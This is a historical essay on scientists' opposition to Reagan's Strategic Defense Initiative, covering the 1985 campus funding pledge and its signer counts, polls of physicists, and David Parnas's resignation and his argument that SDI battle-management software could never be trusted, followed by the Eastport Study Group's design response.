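The pledge's meaning was clear enough for professors who applied for grants, but less clear for graduate students. The text began with a reference to "science and engineering faculty", though thousands of students also signed. A student supported by a professor's grant might depend on SDI money without ever personally soliciting it, and the pledge did not settle whether such a student had to find another project.

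Signing meant a much greater sacrifice for some people than for others. Elliott Lieb, a Princeton professor of physics and mathematics, told Reuters that refusing SDI money would probably hurt individual researchers. His colleague Peter Meyers, an assistant professor, said that other research money was getting tight. But a theorist whose subject didn't interest IST gave up almost nothing. At Cornell, the people most likely to take SDI contracts worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. The published counts don't show how many signers worked in such fields, so they are a much better measure of opposition to SDI than of sacrifice. Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist who had stopped teaching physics to physics and engineering majors to avoid training weapons makers, considered signing relatively easy.

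The invitation to "join us" raised a question about pressure on colleagues. Ruina was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution on this point.

### The number of signers

The campaign spread first through physics departments. By the end of September 1985, about 200 people at Illinois had signed, including 53 of the 73 physics faculty. In early October, *A Commendable Stand*, a student editorial in The Harvard Crimson, reported that a third of Harvard's physicists had signed. At Princeton, 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics and 25 of 42 faculty in mathematics signed. In May 1986, *star wars peace shield or prelude to a new arms race*, in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, gave a figure of 65% for Dartmouth's physics and chemistry professors. Such figures tend to come from campuses where the petition did well, and even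 a leading department like Harvard's could fall short of a majority.

The first national total appeared in December 1985, in Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*. The organisers announced a much larger one at a press conference in Washington on 13 May 1986.

| Date of report or count | Signers in the United States | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 1985 | No total | More than 40 campuses; physics majorities at 12 | The Harvard Crimson |
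| December 1985 | About 2,100 senior academic scientists | Mostly physicists | Physics Today |
| 13 May 1986 | 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate students | Majorities in 59 physics departments | Physics Today |
| October 1986 | Nearly 7,000 faculty and graduate students | Nearly 60% of the combined faculty of 20 leading physics departments | The Christian Science Monitor |
| Early 1988 | More than 7,000 | At least half the faculty in each of 112 physical science and engineering departments | Science for the People |

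Another count from 1986 is slightly higher, at 3,850 faculty and senior researchers and 2,850 graduate students and junior researchers. Its categories are wider, and it may also be later, since people were still signing in May and its total of 6,700 lies between the May and October totals. Either explanation would account for a difference of only 200, so the two counts don't materially conflict.

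Most of the growth in signatures came in the first academic year, and the total in early 1988 was only slightly higher than in October 1986. Vera Kistiakowsky, who had circulated the pledge in MIT's physics department, saw little value in continuing, because few new people were arriving and she did not want to harass those who had already declined. The organisers found more support abroad, where about 5,000 scientists signed, more than 3,000 of them in Japan.

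The department figures are more informative than the totals because they show what share of a group agreed. But the 59 departments were physics "research departments" as the organisers defined them, while the 112 also included other physical sciences and engineering. The increase does not mean that another 53 physics departments had come to support the pledge.

### Computer scientists and engineers

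There seems to be no count of the computer scientists or engineers who signed, though the organisers approached both groups. Physics Today stated that most of the senior signers in December 1985 were physicists, so fewer than half came from all other fields, including chemistry and mathematics. The campus totals don't help much. At Illinois, about 150 of the 200 signers were not among the 53 physics faculty, but they could have been students, chemists or anyone else.

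Engineers appear to have been slower to sign in some places, such as Illinois, where the petition made less headway among them than at Cornell. Even at Cornell, the director of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Worden believed that only a small percentage of people in the technical and engineering communities had signed nationally. He had an obvious interest in saying so and gave no figures, but he was probably right about that population, which was much larger than university faculty and included many employees of defence contractors. Support within universities was more mixed, since the organisers could eventually count some engineering departments among the 112.

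The clearest evidence of refusal by computer scientists is the statement that Clark Thompson, then an assistant professor, circulated in Berkeley's Computer Science Division in late 1985. Its eight signers were Thompson, Eugene Lawler, Manuel Blum, Richard Karp, Denis Baggi, Domenico Ferrari, Arthur Gill and Pat Grosh. Karp and Blum were leading theorists of computation, and they turned down this new source of money just after civilian grants for their field had shrunk at Berkeley.

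Thompson and colleagues took much of their wording from the national pledge, including its description of SDI as a "major step backwards". They made three notable changes:

- They said that a reliable defence of the population was not feasible "in the foreseeable future", which is easier to defend than a claim with no time limit.
- They left out the arguments about academic freedom and legitimacy, so their case rested on feasibility, the arms race and cost.
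- They promised not to apply for or accept support from SDIO by name.

Oddly, the eight did not mention software, even though theirs was the main statement of refusal by computer scientists, who were best placed to make the argument about software. Nothing in the statement depended on knowing how computers work. They may have thought that a common text would carry more weight than a specialised one, or Thompson may simply have adapted the text at hand.

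It is also unclear whether the organisers of the national pledge counted the eight. Other groups wrote their own pledges. At the University of Washington, 29 faculty, research associates and graduate students in atmospheric sciences promised not to apply for or accept SDI research funding (LeBlond 1986, in *Letters*). The national total may therefore miss some people who refused.

### A laboratory letter without a refusal

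Two of the best-known computer scientists supported a much milder protest. John Backus of IBM had invented the programming language FORTRAN, and Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had co-written the Unix operating system. Both had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In March 1986, they and twelve other scientists circulated an open letter to Congress among current and former staff of industrial and government laboratories.

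In the final text, dated 19 June, Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) rejected the impression that scientists almost unanimously supported SDI. They thought the programme had grown without proper technical and policy scrutiny. They believed that making nuclear weapons obsolete was not feasible in the foreseeable future, and that partial defences would escalate the arms race without fundamentally changing deterrence. They also made an economic argument that the campus pledge lacked, asking whether the country could spare so many scientists and engineers at a time of international competition. They wanted Congress to limit SDI "to a scale appropriate to exploratory research" before its momentum became irreversible.

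The letter's signers did not promise to refuse SDI money or work. Pierre Hohenberg, a Bell Labs physicist and one of the letter's sponsors, explained that most laboratory employees did not solicit their own funds, so promising not to seek SDI funds would have been meaningless. A promise not to work on SDI, he said, was "the same as saying you want to quit your job". The campus pledge was possible because professors could refuse one grant and apply for another.

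By October 1986 more than 2,000 people had signed the letter. They risked less than an employee who refused an assignment, but many worked at places deeply involved in SDI research, so officials could not easily dismiss them as outsiders. Philip Anderson, who had retired from Bell Labs after spending most of his career there, supported both protests by signing the Princeton pledge and sponsoring the letter.

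### How representative the signers were

Scientists who didn't sign the pledge might have supported SDI, disliked petitions or never seen this one, so the signatures couldn't show what scientists as a whole thought. To find out, the Union of Concerned Scientists paid a polling firm, Peter D. Hart Research Associates, to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the 1985 directory of the American Physical Society. The interviews took about 25 minutes each, and the Union published the results in March 1986.

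The physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29% and opposed deploying a system by 62% to 23%. Two-thirds thought it unlikely that SDI could defend the whole population, and 83% believed the Soviet Union could develop effective countermeasures even to a system that worked against existing weapons. On these points, the signers of the pledge were in the mainstream of their profession.

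The same physicists favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77% to 21%, and they were nearly evenly split on testing, with 49% against and 43% in favour. More of them than not also thought a defence could protect hardened military targets such as missile silos. A physicist could favour the research and still refuse SDIO's money for it, perhaps because another agency could fund the same work without the politics. But nothing in the reported results suggests that most physicists wanted their colleagues to refuse. The laboratory letter, a request that Congress limit SDI to exploratory research, was closer to their stated views than the pledge was.

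This is compatible with the majorities that the pledge won in leading departments, because those departments were a small part of the profession and the Society's members also included many physicists in industry and government laboratories. Colleagues who meet every day may also influence one another in ways that a telephone interview does not capture.

The Union sponsored the poll and opposed SDI, which is a reason for some caution about how the pollsters framed the questions. But the sample was random, which is a considerable strength, and the margin of error was about four percentage points. Some of the results were also inconvenient for the Union, above all the support for research. The poll counts against the view of Martin Hoffert, spokesman for a group of scientists who supported SDI, that the issue had come down to how liberal or conservative a person was. Among the physicists, 47%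 approved of Reagan's general performance, so at least 18% of the sample approved of him but did not see SDI as a step in the right direction.

A second survey that spring was much weaker. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences who lived in the United States. Of the 530 who replied, 461 were against SDI and 20 in favour. But Shurcliff had opened his letter by calling the programme "doomed to failure", and he intended to use the results to persuade Congress to cut it. Members who agreed with him had more reason to answer, so the ratio of more than 20 to 1 is poor evidence of opinion across the Academy. Still, the 461 opponents made up 31% of everyone he had contacted, a substantial minority even if every member who didn't reply supported SDI.

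The general public was far more hopeful. In a CBS News and *New York Times* survey in November 1985, 58% thought that such a system could work and 27% did not. The signers most needed to change this opinion, and their clearest advantage was that physicists largely agreed with them about the technology. Computer scientists could not cite a measured consensus in their own field, because no one seems to have polled them about SDI, although the defence would depend on their work in every phase of a missile's flight.

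## David Parnas's resignation and his case against the software, June 1985

David Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985 from a panel that advised SDIO on battle-management computing. With his letter he sent eight short essays explaining why nobody would ever be able to trust the software. The eight Berkeley computer scientists who refused SDI money late that year did not mention software. Unlike the pledge's signers, who turned down research grants and relied on the number of signatures, Parnas gave up a paid advisory post and relied on a detailed explanation.

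### A Navy consultant on the panel

Parnas, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, was an American citizen with a secret clearance. He began working for the Navy in 1971, when it asked him to review the design of a new computer. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) recalled finding the design "incredibly inept" and joining scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory in trying to stop the project. They took several years to convince senior officers that it was a waste of money, because contractors and civil servants expected it to advance their careers. In 1978 he began rewriting the navigation and weapon-delivery software of the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft.

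SDIO approached Parnas in May 1985. According to Science for Peace's *Newsworthy*, a bulletin of Canadian scientists, a recruiter asked whether he wanted to help "save the world from nuclear conflagration". The fee was $1,000 a day. Parnas said he hardly knew how to refuse. In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite*, a German essay on his reasons for leaving, Parnas (1987) added that SDI's supporters had described it to him as a way out of the arms race.

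The panel's task was to identify the problems that computer scientists would have to solve before the United States could deploy an effective missile defence. The panel had nine members according to Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, but ten according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. Parnas went to the first meeting, then spent two weeks writing position papers to organise his thoughts. By the end he had concluded that the central problems had no solution.

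In his letter he told SDIO that scientists and engineers had a duty to answer Reagan's request honestly by saying that "we have no technological magic that will accomplish that". He predicted that most of the money would be wasted. As far as the Los Angeles Times knew, no scientist hired by SDIO had quit before.

Commander James Offutt, the SDIO official who received the letter, conceded that current ways of writing programs would probably not be reliable enough. But he told Mohr that SDI was a research programme and that the panel's job was to find new ways. Others complained that Parnas had judged a system before anyone had designed it. Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist who stayed on the panel, said he was not convinced either way.

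Offutt's answer addresses only objections to the programming methods of 1985. Better programming would not remove Parnas's main objections, which concerned the task itself, including the lack of any realistic test. Seitz's caution is harder to dismiss, since the panel had met only once. Two weeks was long enough only if Parnas was right that the difficulties would affect every possible design.

Parnas did not object to military work in general. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) wrote that he had not previously opposed defence efforts or defence-sponsored research, and that his conclusions rested on characteristics peculiar to SDI. He remained a consultant to the Navy after resigning. This record made him an awkward critic for SDI's supporters. It did not fit the account of John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had given artificial intelligence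 its name, who speculated that summer that opponents of the software were partisans who disliked American defence policy and then looked for arguments.

*American Scientist* published all eight essays in the autumn, and a leading computing journal reprinted them in December. Parnas tried to avoid jargon so that people who had never programmed could follow the essays.

### Why a small change can have any effect

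Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. A bridge sags slightly more under an eleven-tonne lorry than under a ten-tonne one, so an engineer who has tested a few loads can calculate the rest. Mathematicians call such behaviour continuous because a small change in the input causes only a small change in the result. Parnas wrote that a continuous system contains "no hidden surprises" as long as its parts stay within their normal range.

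A program, by contrast, jumps between separate states, each a particular combination of stored values and a position in the instructions. Changing a single value can send the program down a different branch, so an input almost identical to one that worked, or a correction to a single line, may produce an entirely different result. A successful test therefore gives little assurance about similar cases.

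Computer hardware also moves between separate states, but design errors in it are much rarer. Parnas attributed this to the fact that manufacturers build hardware from many copies of a few small circuits and can test each kind of circuit completely. Programmers seldom have a reason to write the same thing thousands of times, so software has far more distinct states and lacks the repetition that makes hardware easier to test.

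Suppose, to take an example that is not from the essays, that a program's behaviour depends on 100 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a particular sensor is working or a particular weapon has fired. These conditions have 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. At a billion tests a second, checking them all would take about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Testers don't try every combination, because many conditions are unrelated, but they have to know which combinations they can safely ignore.

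Parnas described two ways to reduce the problem. Programmers can divide a system into small modules and analyse each one fully. They can also replace the mathematics of continuous change with logic, which can describe sudden jumps. He recommended both but thought neither was sufficient. Errors still arose in well-organised systems because nobody could foresee every way the modules would interact, and logical descriptions of real programs were often harder to understand than the programs. He added that most programmers lacked the education to use even these tools.

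Parnas believed that better technology would not remove this difference between software and other engineering. But the difference affects all large programs, including those people trusted with their savings in 1985, so it could not by itself show that SDI was hopeless. People trusted these programs because others had used and corrected them for years. Parnas still had to show that battle-management software could not become trustworthy in the same way.

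### Six features of the battle software

He did so by listing six features of the proposed system and drawing a consequence from each.

| Feature of the battle-management software | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure before the battle how enemy missiles and decoys will behave. | Programmers must guess when they decide how to recognise targets, how often to take readings and how to filter out noise. A wrong guess may cause a subtle but fatal error. |
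| The system is a network, and nobody can predict which computers, sensors, weapons and links will be working during an attack. | The usual methods of keeping a damaged system running are unlikely to work. |
| Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before a war. | No knowledgeable person would have much faith in it. |
| The battle is too short for people to repair the program and allows little chance for them to intervene. | Programmers lose the opportunity to correct errors in use, which is how software becomes reliable. |
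| The computers must meet absolute deadlines, but nobody knows how much work they will have to do. | Designers cannot calculate the worst case, so they cannot be confident that the computers will finish in time. |
| The sensors and weapons have large programs of their own, which different teams will keep changing. | The whole system will be larger than any before it, and each change to a part or a connection may introduce errors. |

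Parnas knew of some progress on "fail-soft" software, which keeps providing some service when parts of a system break down. In his experience, it had succeeded only when engineers could predict the likely failures from past ones, the failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought that a missile defence would meet none of these conditions. For example, its failures would not be independent, because an enemy who can destroy one relay satellite will try to destroy the others at the same time.

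Parnas drew his evidence about repairs from ordinary military practice. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to fix software, and he had heard of debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. After even a minor change to an aircraft's program, engineers tested it at length on the ground and then in flight, where they could come close to battle conditions. Errors still appeared in combat, and SDI might be used in combat only once.

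A second illustration, also not from the essays, shows why it matters that the defence could not be tested realistically even once. Suppose that officials wanted to be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than one battle in 1,000. If it failed once in 1,000 battles, the probability of *n* successes in a row would be 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops below 5% when *n* is about 3,000. Officials would therefore need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Even to show with the same confidence that the defence would fail in fewer than one battle in ten, they would need 29 trials without a failure.

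Engineers could test parts of the system and simulate the rest, and Offutt was convinced that simulation would make realistic testing possible. Simulations provide evidence, but the calculation includes only trials that resemble a real attack, and a simulated attack would contain whatever the American designers expected the Soviet Union to do. If they had overlooked a new kind of decoy when they wrote the program, they would probably overlook it in the simulation too.

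The six features are not equally important to Parnas's argument. Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, designed a university course around the 1985 MIT debate, sponsored by CPSR, in which Parnas argued against Seitz and others. Bowyer reduces Parnas's argument to three premises: the specification depends on an intelligent enemy, nobody can test the system realistically, and nobody can repair it during an attack. Parnas told the MIT audience that his argument did not depend on the program's size. Size and frequent changes would make the job harder, but he thought even a much smaller program would be untrustworthy.

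Bowyer also suggests that the unknown specification might be enough on its own to make the argument. That seems too strong. Every fighter aircraft faces an enemy with unknown tactics, yet air forces come to trust its software because the aircraft flies many missions and engineers correct what goes wrong. Unknown tactics become decisive only when there are no earlier battles to learn from and no time to learn during the battle. Bowyer's three premises are much more persuasive together than separately.

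### Why better methods would not be enough

SDIO could reply that its research would produce new ways of writing software, and Parnas used several of the essays to examine the candidates. He first described the method most programmers used, which a teacher had summed up for him as "Think like a computer." The programmer writes down what the machine must do first, then what it must do next, and continues to the end. This works for short programs. Once a program has branches and loops, the programmer must remember every route to each point and what the stored data mean there, and eventually makes a mistake.

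When several computers work at once, there is no single sequence to follow. Parnas gave the example of a space shuttle flight that could not start because of an unexpected combination of events, even though the shuttle's computers had passed extensive tests. He argued that large programs became usable because programmers expected to get them wrong and corrected them by trial and error.

Researchers in software engineering had developed better methods, and Parnas had contributed one of the best known. He recommended that each module hide its internal decisions from the rest of a program, so that programmers could change one part without understanding all the others. On the A-7 project he had tried to apply these methods to real military software. He concluded that they reduced errors and the need for testing but eliminated neither. He wrote that he could not build the SDI software even with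 unlimited resources, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change this. His judgement carries some weight because he had spent his career developing the kind of methods whose limits he was describing.

Some officials hoped to avoid human programmers altogether. Simon Worden of SDIO said of the battle-management program, "A human programmer can't do this," and said artificial intelligence would have to write and debug it. A contributor to the email digest *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* quoted his remarks from a magazine article (Neumann, 1985).

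Parnas thought people used "artificial intelligence" to mean two different things. One was any use of computers on problems that had previously required human intelligence. These problems had little in common, so a method that recognised speech might be useless for recognising images. The other was expert systems, whose rules programmers drew up by questioning or observing specialists. The rules were usually incomplete and inconsistent, and programmers added new ones whenever the program failed, which made its behaviour hard to predict. This approach again depended on trial and error, which a missile defence system did not allow. Systems that learn from examples would face the same problem, because nobody has examples of a real nuclear attack.

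Parnas was also pessimistic about automatic programming, in which a person describes what a program should do and a computer writes it. He thought the phrase had always meant programming in a more convenient language than the existing ones. Better languages had reduced errors by sparing programmers some of the detail. But people also made mistakes in their descriptions, and a computer could not supply facts about Soviet decoys that its users did not know.

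Program verification seemed more promising because, in principle, a mathematical proof can establish without testing that a program does what its specification requires. Parnas noted that the proofs he had seen were for programs under 500 lines long that performed easily defined tasks. Researchers have since verified much larger programs, so this limit matters less now. His other objection, that a proof shows only that the program matches its specification, still applies. SDI's specification would rest on guesses about the enemy, and if those guesses were wrong, a program proved correct would still carry out the wrong plan.

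The panel soon accepted much of Parnas's argument. Jim Horning, a computer scientist at the Digital Equipment Corporation, spent 13 August with its members and described the visit in Neumann's digest. They agreed with Parnas that current techniques could not produce the software envisaged in the official study on which SDI's plans drew, and that artificial intelligence, automatic programming and verification together would not solve the problem. But they hoped to change the design of the whole defence until the software became manageable. Two members told Horning that they would not be satisfied with a report that ignored Parnas and the other critics.

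### Impossible to build or impossible to trust

In August 1985, McCarthy made the easy mistake of confusing Parnas's argument with the claim that nobody could write the program. He objected that no accepted principle of computer science ruled out writing and debugging a program that was mathematically possible. He took no position on whether SDI was feasible, though he hoped it would work.

Parnas replied in Neumann's digest that McCarthy had criticised his essays without reading them. His own claim, he wrote, was "much weaker and safer": nobody could be sure that programmers had finished debugging the software. Programmers might conceivably produce software that would work perfectly in a war, but nobody could distinguish it beforehand from software that would fail in the first minute. A government has to plan before the war, so it would be no better off for having the good program.

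Parnas did not demand perfection. According to Bowyer, he suggested at MIT that trusting the system should mean being about as confident in it as you are that your car will start when you turn the key. Cars sometimes fail to start, but people rely on them because they have started them many times, and SDI could not provide that experience.

Parnas sometimes went beyond the weaker claim. He told the Los Angeles Times, "I don't believe anybody is going to build this thing," and he said his essays explained why many computer scientists believed that such systems "cannot be built". McCarthy therefore had some excuse for misunderstanding him. The stronger claim is much harder to defend, because nobody can examine every possible design in advance.

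The weaker claim was enough to rule out Reagan's original goal. In a conference paper the following year, *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) called the goal of ending the fear of nuclear weapons "laudable". But the United States could give up deterrence only if it trusted its missile defense. If it could not trust the software, it would have to keep its nuclear missiles, and the fear would remain.

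The argument has less force against a more modest defence, which might make an attacker hesitate because it could work, even if its owners doubted it. Parnas's answer to this, in the 1987 interview, was that SDI would provoke countermeasures and more nuclear weapons. An untrustworthy defence could well have this effect, since American planners would have to assume that it might fail and Soviet planners that it might succeed. But this is a prediction about how governments behave, and someone could reject it while accepting everything Parnas wrote about software.

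### Testimony to the Senate

On 3 December 1985 Parnas debated the issue before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* that Parnas told the senators the software would be vulnerable to catastrophic failure, with "very limited opportunities for realistic testing". He again said that he did other military work and had no political objection to the programme. He added that his criticisms applied to both a centralised system and one that divided control among many computers. SDI's advisers were by then placing much of their hope in a suitable design for the whole system.

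Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice-president of Bell Laboratories who also served on an SDI panel, replied that a large system could compensate for its errors, as the American telephone network did when its parts failed. Parnas answered that telephone companies had used their network extensively, and that it did not have to keep working while an enemy tried to make it fail. At MIT, Danny Cohen, the chairman of Parnas's former panel, mentioned the space shuttle. Parnas similarly replied that NASA could postpone a launch up to the last second, but the president could not ask Moscow for a delay.

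In both replies, Parnas took a complex system that people trusted and identified a feature that made it trustworthy but that SDI would lack. This was effective against individual comparisons, but it did not prove that no design could compensate for the missing features, which was the main question his opponents went on to dispute.

### Taking the money for good research

In his last essay Parnas answered colleagues who accepted that the defence would not work but still wanted SDIO's money. He met this attitude when he resigned. According to Science for Peace, those who urged him to reconsider said there was a great deal of money to spend, "and don't you think you should help us spend it well?" Other colleagues told him that the money was good for the field.

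Parnas (1988), in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*, recalled that when he asked other scientists for comments before resigning, none disputed his technical conclusions. They said that the programme should continue because its money would advance computer science. His sample was hardly representative, and his resignation letter had predicted that SDIO would find experts who disagreed with him. But the attitude was evidently common. In the 1987 interview he said that scientists who knew Reagan's shield was unreal had repeatedly told him that SDI was "good for my laboratory". Old friends had written to him that any way of getting more research money was legitimate.

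Part of Parnas's answer was that the military sponsored computing research inefficiently and ineffectively, so even someone who cared only about science should not expect much from SDI. He thought defence officials chose and supervised projects without enough independent scientific judgement, and he wanted people outside the department to review how it managed research. As an example of the waste, he later said that many of the best people in military research spent their time writing proposals and never got to work on the contracts they won.

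Horning independently made a related point to the panel. He argued that progress in software research depended mainly on the supply of first-rate people, and that a sudden large increase in funding would slow it down by turning researchers into administrators. The panel's members seemed surprised. Horning thought they were so used to huge budgets that they believed money could overcome any technical problem.

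Parnas's claim goes too far as a judgement on military funding in general. The ARPANET was a Pentagon project, and Neumann used it to distribute the digest that carried the dispute between Parnas and McCarthy. The claim is more convincing when applied to SDIO. Unlike the blanket grants of earlier years, SDIO's money served one enormous goal, and it was more than computer scientists could easily use well.

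The moral part of Parnas's answer did not depend on the quality of the research. He wrote that wanting money for worthwhile work did not justify pretending that anyone could build trustworthy battle-management software. In the later essay he used harsher language, writing that taking money for a shield while knowing it was impossible seemed to him like fraud.

This argument is strong against anyone who conceals their doubts, but weaker against a researcher who tells SDIO that the defence will fail and that a grant would still produce useful mathematics. If officials fund the work anyway, the researcher has not deceived them. The people likely to be deceived are members of Congress, who vote for the programme, and the public, who pay for it, believing that it will protect them. An honest grant application does little to inform them, which is why Parnas insisted that the president and the public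 should know.

Parnas's position also differed from that of most people who took SDI money, because SDIO was paying him for his judgement about whether computer scientists could solve its problems. An adviser who keeps quiet about a fatal flaw is failing at the job. A physicist growing crystals on an SDI grant has not promised anyone an opinion about missile defence, so the charge of fraud applies to them less directly than it would have to Parnas. The organisers of the pledge had to rely on the legitimacy argument to reach such people.

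Congress may well never have voted so much money for computer science under its own name, as a supporter of the funding could argue. But that would mean legislators did not think the research was worth the price, and scientists would have been using a false promise of safety to override that decision.

### A professional's duty

In the 1988 essay, Parnas also described what he thought professionals owe society. Stanford University's *David Parnas*, a case study for students, condenses his view into three rules: take responsibility for your own actions, do not ignore ethical questions, and make sure that you are solving the real problem and not just pleasing your superiors. The case study mistakenly describes him as a leader in SDI. He was a consultant who had attended one meeting, so he could do little to change the programme from within except give advice.

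The rule about solving the real problem explains much of his decision. The panel had asked which research problems SDIO should fund, and a cooperative adviser could have supplied a long and interesting list. Parnas thought the real problem was the one Reagan had posed, which was how to make nuclear weapons useless. No list of research topics would solve it, and he feared that producing one would help hide this from the public.

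Colleagues told Parnas that the government had already made up its mind and that one resignation would not stop it. He replied that streets can become clean only if individuals refuse to litter, even though one person's refusal will not clean them. He argued that there would be no programme if everyone who knew that SDI could not provide a trustworthy shield declined to take part.

The littering comparison shows why a person might refuse even when others will not, but it does not settle whether refusing does more good than staying. When someone stops littering, nobody else drops the rubbish instead, but SDIO could replace an adviser, perhaps with someone less critical. This risk turned out to be small for Parnas because his former colleagues read his essays and felt obliged to answer them. An adviser who left quietly, or whose arguments were less well known, could not count on such a response.

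A code of ethics shared by two leading computing societies now supports part of what Parnas did. The passages Bowyer quotes require software engineers to tell a client or employer promptly when they think a project is likely to fail, as Parnas did in his letter. They also require engineers to disclose dangers to "appropriate persons or authorities", which comes closer to justifying his public statements. None of these passages requires an engineer to resign. Parnas could have reported his concerns and kept his seat, so his decision to leave needed the further argument that staying would have made him part of a deception.

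Cohen disagreed with Parnas about what a professional should do. In *SDI: Two Views of Professional Responsibility* (1987), Cohen defended SDI as a contribution to defence, while Parnas called for its cancellation because he saw it as a threat to stability. By then the argument had moved well beyond software. Two experts could agree that professionals must serve the public and still disagree about SDI, because they expected it to affect the risk of war differently.

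### What the resignation cost

Parnas lost his $1,000 a day. In the 1987 interview, he said he had expected to lose all his military contracts as soon as he spoke out, but added, "Surprisingly, I did not." His experience is some evidence against the fear that the Pentagon would punish any critic. But he was already well known, had a university post in Canada, and had worked for the Navy for years on projects it valued. A young researcher in an American department that depended on DARPA would have had less protection. Parnas also did not say in that answer whether the Navy renewed his contracts when they ran out.

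Parnas had insisted in 1985 that his objections were technical, but he later said that he wanted no more contracts with the American military because it was not "a force for security in the world". He said SDI had "opened the eyes of even the voluntarily blind like myself". He did not become a pacifist. He refused to work on nuclear weapons for any country, but he would consider projects that made smaller countries more secure. He also thought it could be right to develop more precise weapons that spared civilians, ideally for an international police force.

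In 1985 Parnas objected to one programme and continued to accept other defence work. By January 1987 he also rejected the programme's sponsor, which the campus pledge never asked its signers to do. His statements from 1985 and 1987 therefore support different conclusions. Because the change came after his resignation, it does not show that his technical argument had been a cover for political views.

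He also became more involved with the organisations that opposed the arms race. CPSR gave him its Norbert Wiener Award in 1987, and according to his curriculum vitae, he was president of Science for Peace from 1990 to 1993. But he complained in the interview that peace groups measured their progress by the size of their marches and spent meetings on old ideas, whereas the Defense Department's meetings could at least reach a decision and act on it.

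## The dispute over whether the software could be trusted, 1985 to 2026

After Parnas resigned, his former colleagues on the SDIO panel spent 17 days of that summer looking for a defence whose software people could trust. Their report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), went to SDIO's director in December. In it, Danny Cohen and the other members thanked Parnas and agreed with him that the software would contain errors, that nobody could test the whole system short of a war, and that no foreseeable advance would produce "10 million lines of error-free code". But they concluded that engineers could develop suitable computers and software within several years, provided that SDIO chose the right overall design for the defence.

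### Designing the defence around its software

SDIO had paid contractors for ten preliminary designs. In the designs the panel saw, engineers had placed the sensors and weapons first and planned to add the battle-management software later, at less than 5% of the total cost. The panel called this the "applique approach". A Pentagon study group chaired by James Fletcher had warned against it in 1983. The contractors ignored the warning and copied a model that the group had offered only as a baseline. In that model, every sensor and weapon had all the information relevant to its work, and a shared file tracked every object in the battle. The panel thought such designs would probably fail because they needed overly sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately.

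The contractors' mistake had an economic cause. Weapons and sensors would account for nearly all of the cost, so a designer could appear to save a lot of money by writing cleverer software that wasted fewer shots. The panel warned that supporters of a clever design could always estimate the savings in dollars, while software experts could not do the same for the added risk of failure. It urged SDIO to choose the simplest software, even if that meant buying more weapons.

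The Eastport Study Group preferred to organise the defence like an army, in which the commander-in-chief does not direct every soldier. Neighbouring satellites would form "battle groups", whose membership would change as the satellites orbited. A group might combine its sensors' readings every hundredth of a second but send only a summary to the level above, which would need an update only every second or so. Missiles move far more slowly than radio signals, so the wider the area a decision covers, the more time the system has to make it. Commanders would still decide whether to let each group fire.

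Smaller programs would be easier to write, and an error in one group would do only local damage. But weapons would sometimes fire at the same missile. The panel estimated from preliminary analysis and simulations that platforms choosing their own targets in the boost phase would need only about 20% more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1988 that outsiders had no access to the analysis or its assumptions.

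A rough calculation, which is not the panel's, suggests that the figure depends on how much of an attack the defence is meant to stop. If 1,000 missiles are rising, every shot hits, and each weapon picks its target at random, destroying a fraction *f* of the missiles takes about −1,000 × ln(1 − *f*) shots, compared with 1,000 × *f* for a coordinated system. Stopping 30% of the missiles would take 357 shots instead of 300, or 19% more, while stopping 90% would take about 2,300 instead of 900, or more than 150% more. Real platforms would do better, because each would choose among nearby missiles and could see which ones had already been destroyed. The proportion of extra shots would still tend to rise with the share of missiles to be stopped, so decentralisation suited a partial defence much better than Reagan's shield.

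The panel also wanted programs that would keep working despite their errors. Several teams could write the same program separately, and the computer could compare the answers. Programs could check for absurd results, such as a sum of metres and grams, and attach a margin of error to their data. A commander should hesitate if the program counted 600 missile launches, give or take 400, but could be justified in activating the defence if the margin were only 4. The panel recommended mathematical proof for a few critical modules, such as the one that released weapons, but thought it more important to keep those modules simple.

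### From one working part to a working whole

The panel based its approach to testing on a comparison with nuclear missiles. The United States had never launched all its missiles at once. But if missiles had hit their targets in 16 of 20 tests, planners could expect similar results in a war, because one missile's breakdown does not normally cause another's. If battle groups were also independent of each other, engineers could test one group thoroughly, partly by sending simulated attacks to the real computers on its satellites, and draw conclusions about the rest.

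This was a serious reply to Parnas. If nobody could rehearse one enormous battle, an obvious remedy was to divide it into many small ones, though Parnas had already rejected that idea in his Senate testimony.

The main difficulty is that groups can all fail for the same reason, even if no group's failure causes another's. Suppose there are 100 groups, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the causes are unrelated, about 90 groups will work, and the chance that all 100 fail is negligible. If the cause is a decoy that no designer thought of, all 100 may fire at it, and the chance of losing the whole defence is 10%. The panel hoped that different suppliers would make different mistakes. That would help with programming errors, but the suppliers would all work from much the same American estimates of Soviet decoys.

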